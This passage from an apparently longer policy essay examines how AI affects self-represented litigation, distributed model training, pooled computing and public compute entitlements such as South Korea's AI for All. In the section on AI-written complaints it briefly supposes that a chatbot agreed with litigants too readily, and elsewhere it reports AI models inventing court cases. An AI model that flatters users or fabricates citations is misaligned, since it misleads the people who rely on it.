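Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used requests to waive the court fee to check whether the new plaintiffs were poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the rise in filings, that implies about 31% more cases from self-represented plaintiffs with waivers and 72% more from those without. Poorer people seem to have gained some access, but less than others did.

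Individuals can share legal know-how for little money. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes immigrants suing in federal court in Vermont to make the government process their long-delayed applications. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100. Guides on Reddit tell applicants to draft the complaint with Microsoft's free Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and file in Vermont because the court is supposedly quick. Each applicant is a one-shotter, but the guides give them some of a repeat player's experience, including advice on where to file.

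### Better-looking complaints

Getting into court is easier than winning there. "It's still very, very, very rare that a pro-se litigant wins their case," Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. ("Pro se" means without a lawyer.)

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. He scored each one for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI models overuse. Among complaints that people had written freely, without a court form:

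| | Looked AI-written | Other complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where a court gave judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row is very weak evidence, because it compares 3 wins in 47 judgments with 28 in 333. The difference in dismissals is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that using AI hurts a case. AI may have led people to file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped, perhaps because a chatbot agreed with them too readily. The comparison also counts only visible AI use. Someone who asked an AI for advice and then wrote the complaint herself would probably be in the other column, and she might be a more careful user.

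Cohen-Sasson points out that more people can win even if the success rate stays the same. If one plaintiff in a hundred won, doubling the cases from about 20,000 to 40,000 would add 200 winners. It would also add 19,800 people who sued and didn't win, some of whom may have paid the $405 filing fee for nothing. Like Cohen-Sasson, a critic in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is hopeful, reading Shah and Levy's results as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer.

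### Cases that don't exist

AI models sometimes invent court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, counts cases in which courts have sanctioned people for AI-generated errors. He had counted more than 1,200 by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A federal court ordered one Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700.

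Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies see fabricated citations and long-discredited arguments throughout the new lawsuits individuals have filed against the companies. But LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that a former homeowner's lawyers caught the insurer's side citing cases that didn't exist.

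The disadvantage from citing nonexistent cases should be fairly easy to fix. Looking up whether a case exists is reliable and takes almost no compute, so a well-designed agent could do it before every filing. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and a company's experienced lawyer is more likely to notice when it doesn't.

### More paper on both sides

Law firms use AI too. A Stanford study of state courts found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* puts the share at 72% for complaints from people without lawyers and 34% for those from lawyers. The exact numbers are uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding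 State Court Houses*. The researchers calibrated their estimates with filings that cited invented cases, which were almost certainly prepared with AI.

The California figures also leave out debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. This omission matters because a collector that files thousands of nearly identical claims could gain a lot from automation. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that contract cases in state courts are rising, while real-estate cases and torts (such as injury claims) are not. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts sees no economic explanation. She thinks the cause may be AI, used by either debt collectors or people without lawyers, but court administrators don't know for certain.

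Self-represented federal cases have also become busier, averaging 23.3 entries on the court's record in their first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9. Because the number of these cases nearly doubled as well, their total entries per court rose 158%. The Decoder reports that cases with lawyers produced 23% more entries each.

Daly fears "automated attrition", in which ever more motions and demands for documents raise everyone's costs without changing who wins. He is probably too pessimistic about debt cases, where a defendant can change the result just by answering the lawsuit. In longer cases, though, attrition could make the poorer side lose a case it would otherwise have won, because it runs out of money first.

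Individuals can also wear down an opponent by driving up its legal bills. In Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, lawyers say floods of AI-written motions have raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. A company that faces many such lawsuits can spread the cost of handling them. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* recommends a standard early assessment for every claim. If setting one up costs $50,000 and the company faces 500 claims, the setup cost is $100 per claim.

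Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint in under a month. He then used ChatGPT and Claude to help him submit 50 more filings, and court staff had to process every one before the judge dismissed the case again. The judge then ordered that any more would be "shredded without any additional notice", which an ordinary defendant can't do.

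Courts can't easily add judges, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. A court that can finish 100 cases a week will keep up if it receives 98, but if filings rise by 5%, it will fall behind by about three cases a week, or 150 a year. Federal cases hadn't slowed by the end of 2025, according to Shah and Levy, so judges and their staff seem to have absorbed the extra work. Some courts are trying AI themselves. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that judges in Los Angeles have discussed using a tool called Learned Hand on prisoners' claims of racial bias.

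If courts slow down, whoever keeps the money in the meantime will benefit. In an English rent dispute, that is the tenant, who goes on paying the old rent. In a claim for unpaid wages, it is the employer.

### Answers and endurance

NCSC's *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* gives the example of a homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 for a new bathroom that he never built. If she has a 70% chance of winning and a lawyer would take a third of whatever she gets, the lawyer could expect about $5,800, which isn't much for 40 hours of work. An AI model can draft a decent petition for her almost free. If the contractor has no defence, her bank statement and a photograph of the old bathroom may be enough evidence.

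Suppose the contractor claims that he did the work, demands two years of her messages, questions her under oath and hires an expert. Her agent can sort the messages in minutes, but she has to take days off work and find her own expert. Her claim is worth $17,500 on average, so if the contractor can push her remaining costs above that, she is better off giving up, even though she would probably win. AI can still help her. If it saves her $15,000 in legal fees and leaves her with $8,000 in other costs, it is worth continuing a case she would otherwise have dropped.

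AI help may even the odds more directly in health-insurance appeals than in court. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that people with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed their decisions in 44% of those appeals. These figures cover all appeals, so they don't show how well AI-written ones do. People also tend to appeal when they have a good case, so the success rate would probably fall if everyone appealed. But a letter that costs pennies would be worth sending even if the success rate were much lower.

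Shah and Levy's data fit this distinction reasonably well. Self-representation rose sharply in the kinds of case where it was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed in others, such as patents and product liability. Although a civil rights case is simple to start, the plaintiff may still need internal documents and witnesses to win it, which could help explain why so many more people are filing than winning.

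### Limiting what each side can spend

Courts already have several ways to stop a party from winning just by outlasting its opponent. In American federal courts, a party can normally send an opponent up to 25 written questions, and each side can question up to ten witnesses before trial. A judge can allow more, but a company can't have its agents send 10,000 questions without that permission.

Page limits similarly cap how much the opponent and the judge have to read, which matters more as text becomes easier to produce. They don't limit the thinking behind those pages, so a landlord could still have a thousand agents work on a ten-page argument. The extra agents may not help much if one agent's best argument is already hard to improve on.

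Small-claims courts keep the procedure short. In England, the loser of a small claim usually doesn't pay for the winner's lawyer, so a company that hires an expensive barrister for a £2,000 dispute usually bears that expense even if it wins. California generally doesn't let lawyers speak for the parties at a small-claims hearing. Both sides can still prepare with AI, but each has to explain its case in person.

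Fee shifting, which makes the loser pay some of the winner's costs, has a less obvious effect. Legal fees used to discourage weak claims, and AI largely removes them. Suppose someone considers a $5,000 federal claim. The filing fee is $405, AI costs $10, a lawyer would cost $3,000, and the defendant would spend $5,000 on its defence. Ignoring her time, the claim is worth filing if her chance of winning is above:

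| Arrangement | Minimum chance |
| --- | --- |
| She hires a lawyer, and each side pays its own costs | 68% |
| She uses AI, and each side pays its own costs | 8% |
| She uses AI, and the loser pays everything | 52% |
| She uses AI, and the loser pays at most $500 of the winner's costs | 15% |

Making the loser pay all the legal costs would stop many weak claims, but it would bring back Galanter's problem. A company with hundreds of cases can treat a lost $5,000 as an ordinary expense. A tenant with a 60% chance of winning has a 40% chance of owing more than she has, and she might reasonably decide not to go to court. A cap on what the loser pays would keep some of the deterrent without that risk.

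To attract lawyers to small but important cases, some American laws make a losing company pay the winner's legal fees but don't make a losing individual pay the company's. People who represent themselves generally can't claim those fees, since they had no lawyer to pay. A company that wrongs a thousand people may therefore pay less if they use AI to represent themselves than if they hire lawyers.

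## Pooling many people's computers

A thousand people with the same complaint about a company could pool their computers as well as share legal advice. Most of them own a computer that sits idle for much of the day, and together those computers might run, or even train, a model that none of them could handle alone. Volunteers have pooled idle computers for scientific work since the 1990s.

### Work that splits into separate pieces

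SETI@home, which began in 1999, used volunteers' computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life. It cut the recordings into small chunks, sent each computer a chunk and collected the results. Folding@home does much the same with simulations of how proteins move, which can help researchers find drugs.

In early 2020 Folding@home began studying the virus that causes COVID-19. IPS News reports that it grew from 30,000 volunteers in February to 400,000 in March, that another 300,000 joined later, and that the project ran out of simulations to give them. Folding@home says it had over 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores at its peak. Estimates of its speed range from 1.01 × 10^18 operations a second (Tom's Hardware, *Folding@Home's Exascale Compute Power Helped Unravel Covid's Secrets*) to 2.43 × 10^18 (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over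 the internet scale?*, 2025). *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) gives 1.5 × 10^18, but that figure counts every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days.

On paper, about 1,200 H100s could match even the highest estimate. (This is a little unfair to Folding@home, whose operations were more precise than the 8-bit ones in an H100's rating.)

These projects suited home computers because each computer could work for hours on a small amount of data without communicating with the others. If a volunteer turned their computer off, the project gave the same piece of work to someone else. Some AI work can be divided in the same way. For example, a thousand volunteers' computers could each make one independent attempt at a maths problem, provided every computer could hold the whole model.

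### Why training is harder

When chips train a model together, each one processes some data and works out a small change to the model's parameters, then they must all combine their changes before continuing. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

A model with 72 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 144 gigabytes. Sending it once takes about 3.2 hours over a decent home connection of 100 megabits a second, and about 3 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a speed data centres use between machines. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over ordinary home connections if the computers exchanged every update in full.

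Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, greatly reduced the problem by having the computers communicate less often:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone for many steps, perhaps 500, on its own share of the data.
3. Each works out how far its parameters have moved and sends only that difference, which later versions compress.
4. The participants average the differences, apply the result to the shared model and start again.

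With eight participants, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed the differences much further. Out of every 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It kept a record of what it had left out and added most of that to the next round. Each update was therefore

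72 billion × (64 ÷ 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

which is 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits.

Lidin and colleagues report that, with 20 participants, 20 minutes of training was followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The connection speed they give, 500 megabits a second, doesn't fit this very well, because downloading the other 19 participants' updates, about 37 gigabytes, would take around ten minutes. Perhaps they meant megabytes. If the speed really was 500 megabits a second, the chips would have been busy about two-thirds of the time, which is worse but still workable.

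DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as more people join, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

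### Splitting the model itself

In DiLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store recent changes as well as the parameters. For a 72-billion-parameter model, each participant would need about 1.15 terabytes, the combined memory of 36 top gaming cards.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a way round this from the company Pluralis. They split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, and each machine held only one stage. A machine ran text through the few layers in its stage, then passed the result to a machine holding the next stage. They designed the model so that these results took up a hundredth of the usual space.

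This method works better for larger models. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer but only doubles the data that passes between stages, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for each other.

### The largest runs

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s |
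| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 44 company machines and about 60 from contributors |

Covenant-72B may not be the largest model trained this way. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes another of about that size. Both claims come from the developers, and a large parameter count proves little unless the model was also trained on a lot of text.

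Prime Intellect and Nous Research have also used distributed machines to improve existing models. For Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, over 800 machines generated reasoning for a model with 32 billion parameters to learn from. This work is easier to distribute because each machine can write its answers separately. But Prime Intellect went back to a centralised set-up for INTELLECT-3, a larger run. Nous Research did the later training of Hermes 4.3 over its own network, using machines "spread out through data centers", according to *Introducing Hermes 4.3*.

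Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would get. The chat version of Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of a set of competition maths problems. Lidin and colleagues compared it only with old models.

Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored 151.6. For now, the tenant gets a far better model by downloading one a company trained than by helping strangers train one.

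### Home computers or small data centres

Few of Covenant-72B's participants could have been people with a spare computer, because a server with eight B200s costs several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 took part over the whole run, with an average of 17 contributing at a time. They were independent of the large technology companies, but most were probably more like small data centres than SETI@home's volunteers.

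Pluralis-8B looks more like a project for individuals, though many of its machines may not have been home computers. Contributors supplied 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards. (In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an investor whose fund backs Pluralis describes these as "thousands" of graphics processors.) Half of the machines had at least 504 gigabytes of RAM, while a good gaming PC might have 64. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs combine home computers with rented cloud machines and small operators on graphics-card marketplaces, but doesn't give the proportions.

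Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. It ran all the machines for the first and last stages, and four for each of the five stages in between. If its machines in the middle stages were as fast as its others, the company provided about 56% of the computing power.

Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, but 404 of them never got in, usually because the run had reached its limit of 60 contributors. Avraham and colleagues also chose not to add machines to the slowest stage, because extra copies would have been more likely to drift apart. More volunteers alone therefore wouldn't have made the run much faster.

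Even universities would have trouble pooling their machines. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that their software is incompatible, their firewalls block outside connections, and no single operator controls all the machines.

### Running a model on other people's machines

A group that can't train a good model could still pool its computers to run one. Petals, a system released in 2022, splits a model's layers across volunteers' graphics cards. It ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token a second.

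The delay comes mostly from the connections. A model has to finish one token before it starts the next, and every token passes through all the machines in turn:

time per token ≈ number of machines × delay between them

Kimi K2.6 needs at least sixteen gaming cards to hold its parameters. With one card in each home and a 30-millisecond delay between homes, generating a token takes about half a second. The tenant's rent application, with 30,000 tokens of reasoning and text, would take around four hours, which is fine for an overnight job but too slow for a conversation. Her own computer could speed this up by running a small model that predicts several tokens ahead, which the sixteen machines then check in a single pass. If they accepted three tokens per pass, the job would take about 80 minutes.

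The pool would be much better at handling many requests at once. While one machine works on her token, the other fifteen can work on other people's, so the total output can be respectable even though each person has to wait for their answer.

Privacy is harder to fix. Encryption protects her messages on the way to another machine, but that machine has to work on unencrypted numbers computed from them, and its owner may be able to use those numbers to reconstruct the text. In an open pool, one of the owners could be her landlord. A tenants' association could limit its pool to members, but it would then have fewer machines.

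A stranger could also save electricity by returning made-up results or running a smaller model. One defence is to repeat a random sample of the work on a trusted machine. If the pool checks 5% of jobs, someone who cheats on 100 jobs has a 0.95^100 chance of escaping detection, or about 0.6%. Graphics cards can round numbers differently, so the check has to allow for tiny mismatches.

Training runs need their own checks. Covenant-72B's software tested whether a participant's update improved the model, and whether it helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. Someone who copied another participant's update would tend to fail the second test. Pluralis checked that contributors were running its software unmodified before it let them in, so a company controlled who could join even this open network.

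### Compared with a large data centre

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could train models at about 3 × 10^20 operations a second. It put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17, about 300 times less, but that looks too high for the Covenant-72B run. Twenty participants processed about 236 million tokens in each 21-minute round. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run performed only about 8 × 10^16 operations a second.

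| Network | Operations a second | How many times larger the data centre is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pluralis-8B | 9 × 10^15 | 34,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 8 × 10^16 | 3,700 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 120 |

In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, it takes nearly five of the top gaming cards to match one H100. Matching a data centre with 300,000 H100s would take about 1.4 million cards. Pluralis-8B got 63% as much training out of its hardware as a central cluster would have. At that efficiency, the match would take 2.2 million cards. If people ran their cards for only eight hours a day, it would take nearly 7 million, or 24 times as many graphics cards as Folding@home had.

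Decentralised training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest centralised runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, and doesn't expect decentralised training to catch up this decade. It thinks today's networks have room to grow 30- to 3,000-fold, judging by Folding@home and the roughly $30 billion of equipment behind Bitcoin.

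Large companies can use these methods too. Douillard and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a single training run over a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats training across one developer's sites as one of two new ways to train models, alongside training by communities over the internet. These methods are much easier to use for a company with a dozen data centres linked by its own fibre than for a million households.

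### Electricity and free-riders

Fair Observer's investor argues that home computers are cheap to use because people have already bought them and don't pay to cool them. They do pay for electricity. Suppose a gaming PC draws 700 watts and electricity costs 27p a kilowatt-hour. Matching one H100 with nearly five such PCs costs about 89p an hour, and dividing by 0.63 for the lower efficiency gives about £1.40, or $1.90. Renting an H100 costs roughly $2. So the electricity alone nearly cancels the advantage of already owning the hardware. (Winter is an exception for anyone with electric heating, since the computer warms the room just as well.)

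Even if the electricity were cheaper, pooled training would have the same free-rider problem as Krier's coalition of residents. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, including a landlord who contributed nothing. Folding@home relied on goodwill, which was plentiful during the pandemic, while Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants for useful contributions.

That gives people a reason to take part, but also makes the project depend on the network. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left the network soon afterwards, and that those who stayed planned a trillion-parameter model. A later model from the same part of the network, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters.

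Pluralis wants to keep free-riders from using the finished model. Since no machine holds every stage of the model, contributors could charge outsiders to use it and share the income. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops a method to stop anyone from collecting all the stages. The income might pay for better models, but the tenant couldn't download one and run it privately at home.

### Renting together

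People could pool their money instead of their machines. If 4,000 tenants each paid $20 a month, their $80,000 would rent about 55 H100-equivalents day and night at $2 an hour each. At 21 agents per H100-equivalent, the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.6 on medium-length requests, they could run about 1,150 agents at once, or nearly seven hours of agent time per tenant per day. The chips would be in one place, so the half-second delays would disappear.

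But rented chips cost the same when nobody is using them. If the members all wanted their agents in the evening and used only a quarter of the capacity, each would get less than two hours. A company that sells a model by the token has less of this problem because it can fill the quiet hours with other customers' work. In a sense, its customers have already pooled their money. A small group would therefore often do better buying tokens through a shared account, which would also let its members share one stored file of rents.

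Free-riding is easier to prevent here than with a public model, because the group can refuse service to people who haven't paid. But members may overuse a shared account. If 4,000 people split the bill equally, someone who uses an extra $10 of compute pays a quarter of a cent of that cost. The group would need to give each member a quota or charge for heavy use.

Such a group could hope to match its landlord in a rent dispute. Its $960,000 a year is large compared with the £2.88 million the landlord stands to gain from the rent rise. Matching the company that spends $1 billion a year would take 4.2 million people with $240 each. The Co-op, a British grocery chain owned by its customers, has more members than that, but they only had to pay £1 to join.

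## Public entitlements to compute

Persuading 4.2 million people to pay $240 each would be hard, but a government can collect the money in tax and spend it on compute for everyone. It could also require the companies that own the chips to share them. South Korea plans to launch a national AI service on 15 December 2026, and others have proposed measures ranging from tradable shares of compute to rules for data centres.

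These remedies can raise the least compute that anyone has, or they can narrow the gap in compute between a person and an institution.

| Remedy | Effect on the floor | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free service | Raises it to whatever the service offers | Small, because institutions can buy more |
| Personal quota | Raises it by a known amount | Small, for the same reason |
| Tradable share | Raises it, as compute or as cash | Small, and none once people sell |
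| Publicly owned capacity | Raises it for people who may use it | Depends on its size and who uses it |
| Access duties on owners | Helps people whom a provider would refuse or overcharge | Small, because institutions get the same terms |
| Limits on the largest users | None directly | Narrows it |

Suppose a tenant has 1 unit of compute and her landlord has 1,000. With *r* = 0.5 in Tullock's formula, her chance of winning is about 3%. A quota that gives each side ten more units raises it to about 9%, as does capping the landlord at 100 units instead. The quota seems better, since it also gives her eleven times as much compute for everything else she does. But against an opponent with 4.2 million times her compute, the same quota would leave her with a chance of about 0.2%.

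### Altman's universal basic compute

In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that universal basic compute might suit the future better than universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) quotes him as saying everybody would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. In the longer transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he adds that people would own part of the productivity instead of receiving dollars.

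TechSpot points out that he never gave further details. The size of the slice and who would pay for it both matter a lot.

Altman had already backed a large trial of cash payments. It gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, according to Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*. People who received the larger payments spent more on basics such as food and housing and worked only slightly less. Their physical health and long-term finances didn't significantly improve.

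Those payments came to $12,000 a year. An equal share of all the world's AI compute would have cost about $30 a year to rent in 2025, 400 times less. So for now, universal basic compute would be a very poor replacement for a basic income, though it could still be a useful supply of AI.

In 2026 Altman described a more ordinary business at a BlackRock infrastructure conference, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*. He said people would eventually buy AI as they buy electricity or water, and pay for what they used. He also said he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", though he admitted the phrase hadn't quite worked out for the energy industry.

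Selling AI by the meter doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum amount, but it could be combined with his earlier idea by making everyone's first few hours free.

### A tenth of the world's compute

Suppose governments set aside 10% of the world's AI compute and shared it equally among everyone. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 10% would be 2 million, or one for every 4,100 people. Each person would get the use of one H100 for about 2.1 hours a year, worth a little over $4 at $2 an hour.

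On the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, that would run one agent for about 150 hours a year on short requests, 45 hours on medium ones or nearly 4 hours on very long ones. The tenant's application takes about 14 minutes of agent time, so she could have nearly 190 such applications written a year.

The gap would hardly change. By Epoch AI's estimate, Google would still have 4.5 million H100-equivalents after giving up a tenth of its compute. That is more than twice everyone's shares combined and about 18 billion times one person's share.

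If the landlord's 4,000 tenants pooled their shares, they would have roughly one H100 running all year, enough for about 20 agents at once on medium requests. The whole world's shares combined would slightly exceed the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

Renting the 2 million H100-equivalents would cost about $35 billion a year, compared with the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies spend on AI chips and data centres. The full cost would be higher, because somebody would also have to run the service and provide a model.

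The value of an entitlement would also depend on whether the law set it as a percentage of total compute or a fixed amount. If the world's compute grew to 50 million H100-equivalents, a 10% entitlement would rise from 2.1 hours a year to 5.3. A fixed entitlement of 2.1 hours would provide as much computing as before, but it would shrink to 4% of the total and fall behind what institutions had.

### If people sell their shares

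Altman wanted people to be able to resell their compute. If half of the world's population did so under the 10% scheme, companies would buy back 1 million H100-equivalents for about $17.5 billion a year. They would then have most of the compute they had before, and each seller would receive a little over $4 a year. For the sellers, the scheme would amount to a small income payment funded by a tax on chip owners.

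Poor people would probably be the first to sell. Four dollars matters more to them, and they are less likely to own a business that could use the compute. Selling can still be a reasonable choice. A tenant with no dispute this year may have little use for 45 hours of agent time, and the money would help with her rent.

But each sale also affects other people. If she sells her share to a company that sets rents, she receives the whole price, while tenants across the city face the company's extra agents. She is much like the tenant who accepts $50,000 to drop a case that could have helped 3,999 others.

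Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state firms. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. The comparison is imperfect because the vouchers were issued only once, while a compute entitlement could renew every month. Someone who sold their allowance in March would then get a new one in April. A law could allow people to sell a month's allowance but not the right to future ones.

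A complete ban on sales would keep the compute with its intended owners but waste some of it, because few people need the same amount every month and unused chip time can't be stored. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since anyone could lend a company their password.

A better compromise might be to let people save credits for a year or so and give them to another person or a non-profit group, but not sell them. Most members of a tenants' association could then give their credits to the few who had a dispute. The provider would still have to plan for busy periods, since saving credits doesn't increase the number of chips available then.

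### South Korea's AI for All

South Korea has chosen a free service instead of a tradable share. In August, its science ministry picked three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, from six applicants, according to Seoul Shinmun's *SKT·카카오·KT, ‘모두의 AI’ 사업자 선정…연내 서비스 출시* (2026). The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?* reports that each will provide a free general chatbot without usage limits. The companies are doing final checks before the launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

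The companies also plan agents that can find public services, fill in applications, make bookings and pay. SK Telecom's service will work by phone call and text message, which should help people who struggle with apps. Kakao's will be inside KakaoTalk, a messaging app with 49 million users in a country of about 52 million people.

At least half of each service's model use must come from qualifying Korean models, and at least another 30% from models made by other Korean companies. If those shares don't overlap, foreign models can account for at most 20%. Naver, South Korea's biggest internet company, didn't apply. Channel 24's *Південна Корея зробить штучний інтелект безкоштовним для всіх 52 мільйонів громадян* reports that Naver objected to using competitors' models and to the short deadline.

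These rules support Korean developers and also protect users from losing access to foreign services. SK Telecom's chief executive warned that daily life could stop if access to foreign AI were cut off, according to Segye Ilbo's *전화·카톡·검색으로 쓰는 국산 AI… ‘모두의 인공지능’ 개발 속도*. Such a cutoff is plausible, since in June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its best models.

Users of the free service may get a weaker agent than those who pay for a foreign one. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet on 1 December that the service had reached about 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones, but conceded that Korean models hadn't yet caught up at reasoning. Pressian's *'외국 AI 90% 성능, 공짜로 쓴다'…"12월 15일 '모두의 AI' 정식 서비스* mentions no test behind the 90% figure.

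### What 512 chips can do

For 2026 the government supplied 512 Nvidia B200 chips for the three groups to share, about one for every 100,000 residents. It proposed 250 billion won (about €155 million) for the service in 2027. Segye Ilbo reports that 170 billion of this would be spent on renting about 2,000 B200s, 50 billion would go towards agents, and each group would get 10 billion for running costs and safety.

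A ministry official said 2,000 chips could serve about 10 million people a day (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*). At the same ratio, 512 chips could serve about 2.6 million, or 5% of the population. The table compares this with the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, counting each B200 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

| | 512 chips | 2,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 1,160 | 4,550 |
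| Daily users, at the official's ratio | 2.6 million | 10 million |
| Agents at once, 8,000-token requests | 83,000 | 320,000 |
| Agents at once, 25,000-token requests | 24,000 | 95,000 |
| Agents at once, 128,000-token requests | 2,100 | 8,200 |

For medium-length requests, the 2,000 chips would give each of 10 million users about 14 minutes of agent time a day. A tenant's application takes almost exactly that long, so the official's estimate looks reasonable for ordinary use. Users would get less time in busy hours because people tend to be awake at the same time.

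The companies can get more use out of the chips. KT sends everyday questions to smaller models, which it says saves 16% to 20% of tokens, and it is adding Korean-made AI processors, according to 민 (2026), in *KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출시… AI 엮어 검색서 실행까지*.

No company could provide "unlimited" use if everyone took it literally. If 10 million people each kept an agent busy all day on medium-length requests, they would need about 210,000 B200s. That is most of the 260,000 AI chips the government plans to bring into the country by 2030, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *배경훈 “올해 말 ‘모두의 AI’ 서비스 개시…전 국민이 한글처럼 사용하게 될 것*. The companies will probably have to slow down heavy users, which would make the free service more like a personal quota.

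The final budget for AI for All isn't clear either. South Korea's parliament passed the science ministry's 2027 budget in early December, but the short outline in SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* doesn't give an amount for the service. The proposed 250 billion won is about €3 per resident, or €15.50 for each of the 10 million daily users, so the service is cheap as long as people use it lightly.

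### Free service or coupons

President Lee Jae Myung no longer seems to want the service to be simply free. In May, according to Money Today's *이재명 "K-AI, 기본 기능은 무료 제공돼야…시장 원리 맡길 일 아냐"* (2026), he said everyone should have the basic functions and that the market shouldn't limit them to people with money. At the December meeting, he said he opposed making it free because people undervalue what they don't pay for. He suggested giving people coupons so that the companies would have to compete for users.

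A compute voucher that people couldn't sell would work like a personal quota. It would let users take the government's money to another company, but they would know to switch only if they could tell that their agent was doing badly. In Anthropic's market for used goods, people whose agents used the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were at a disadvantage.

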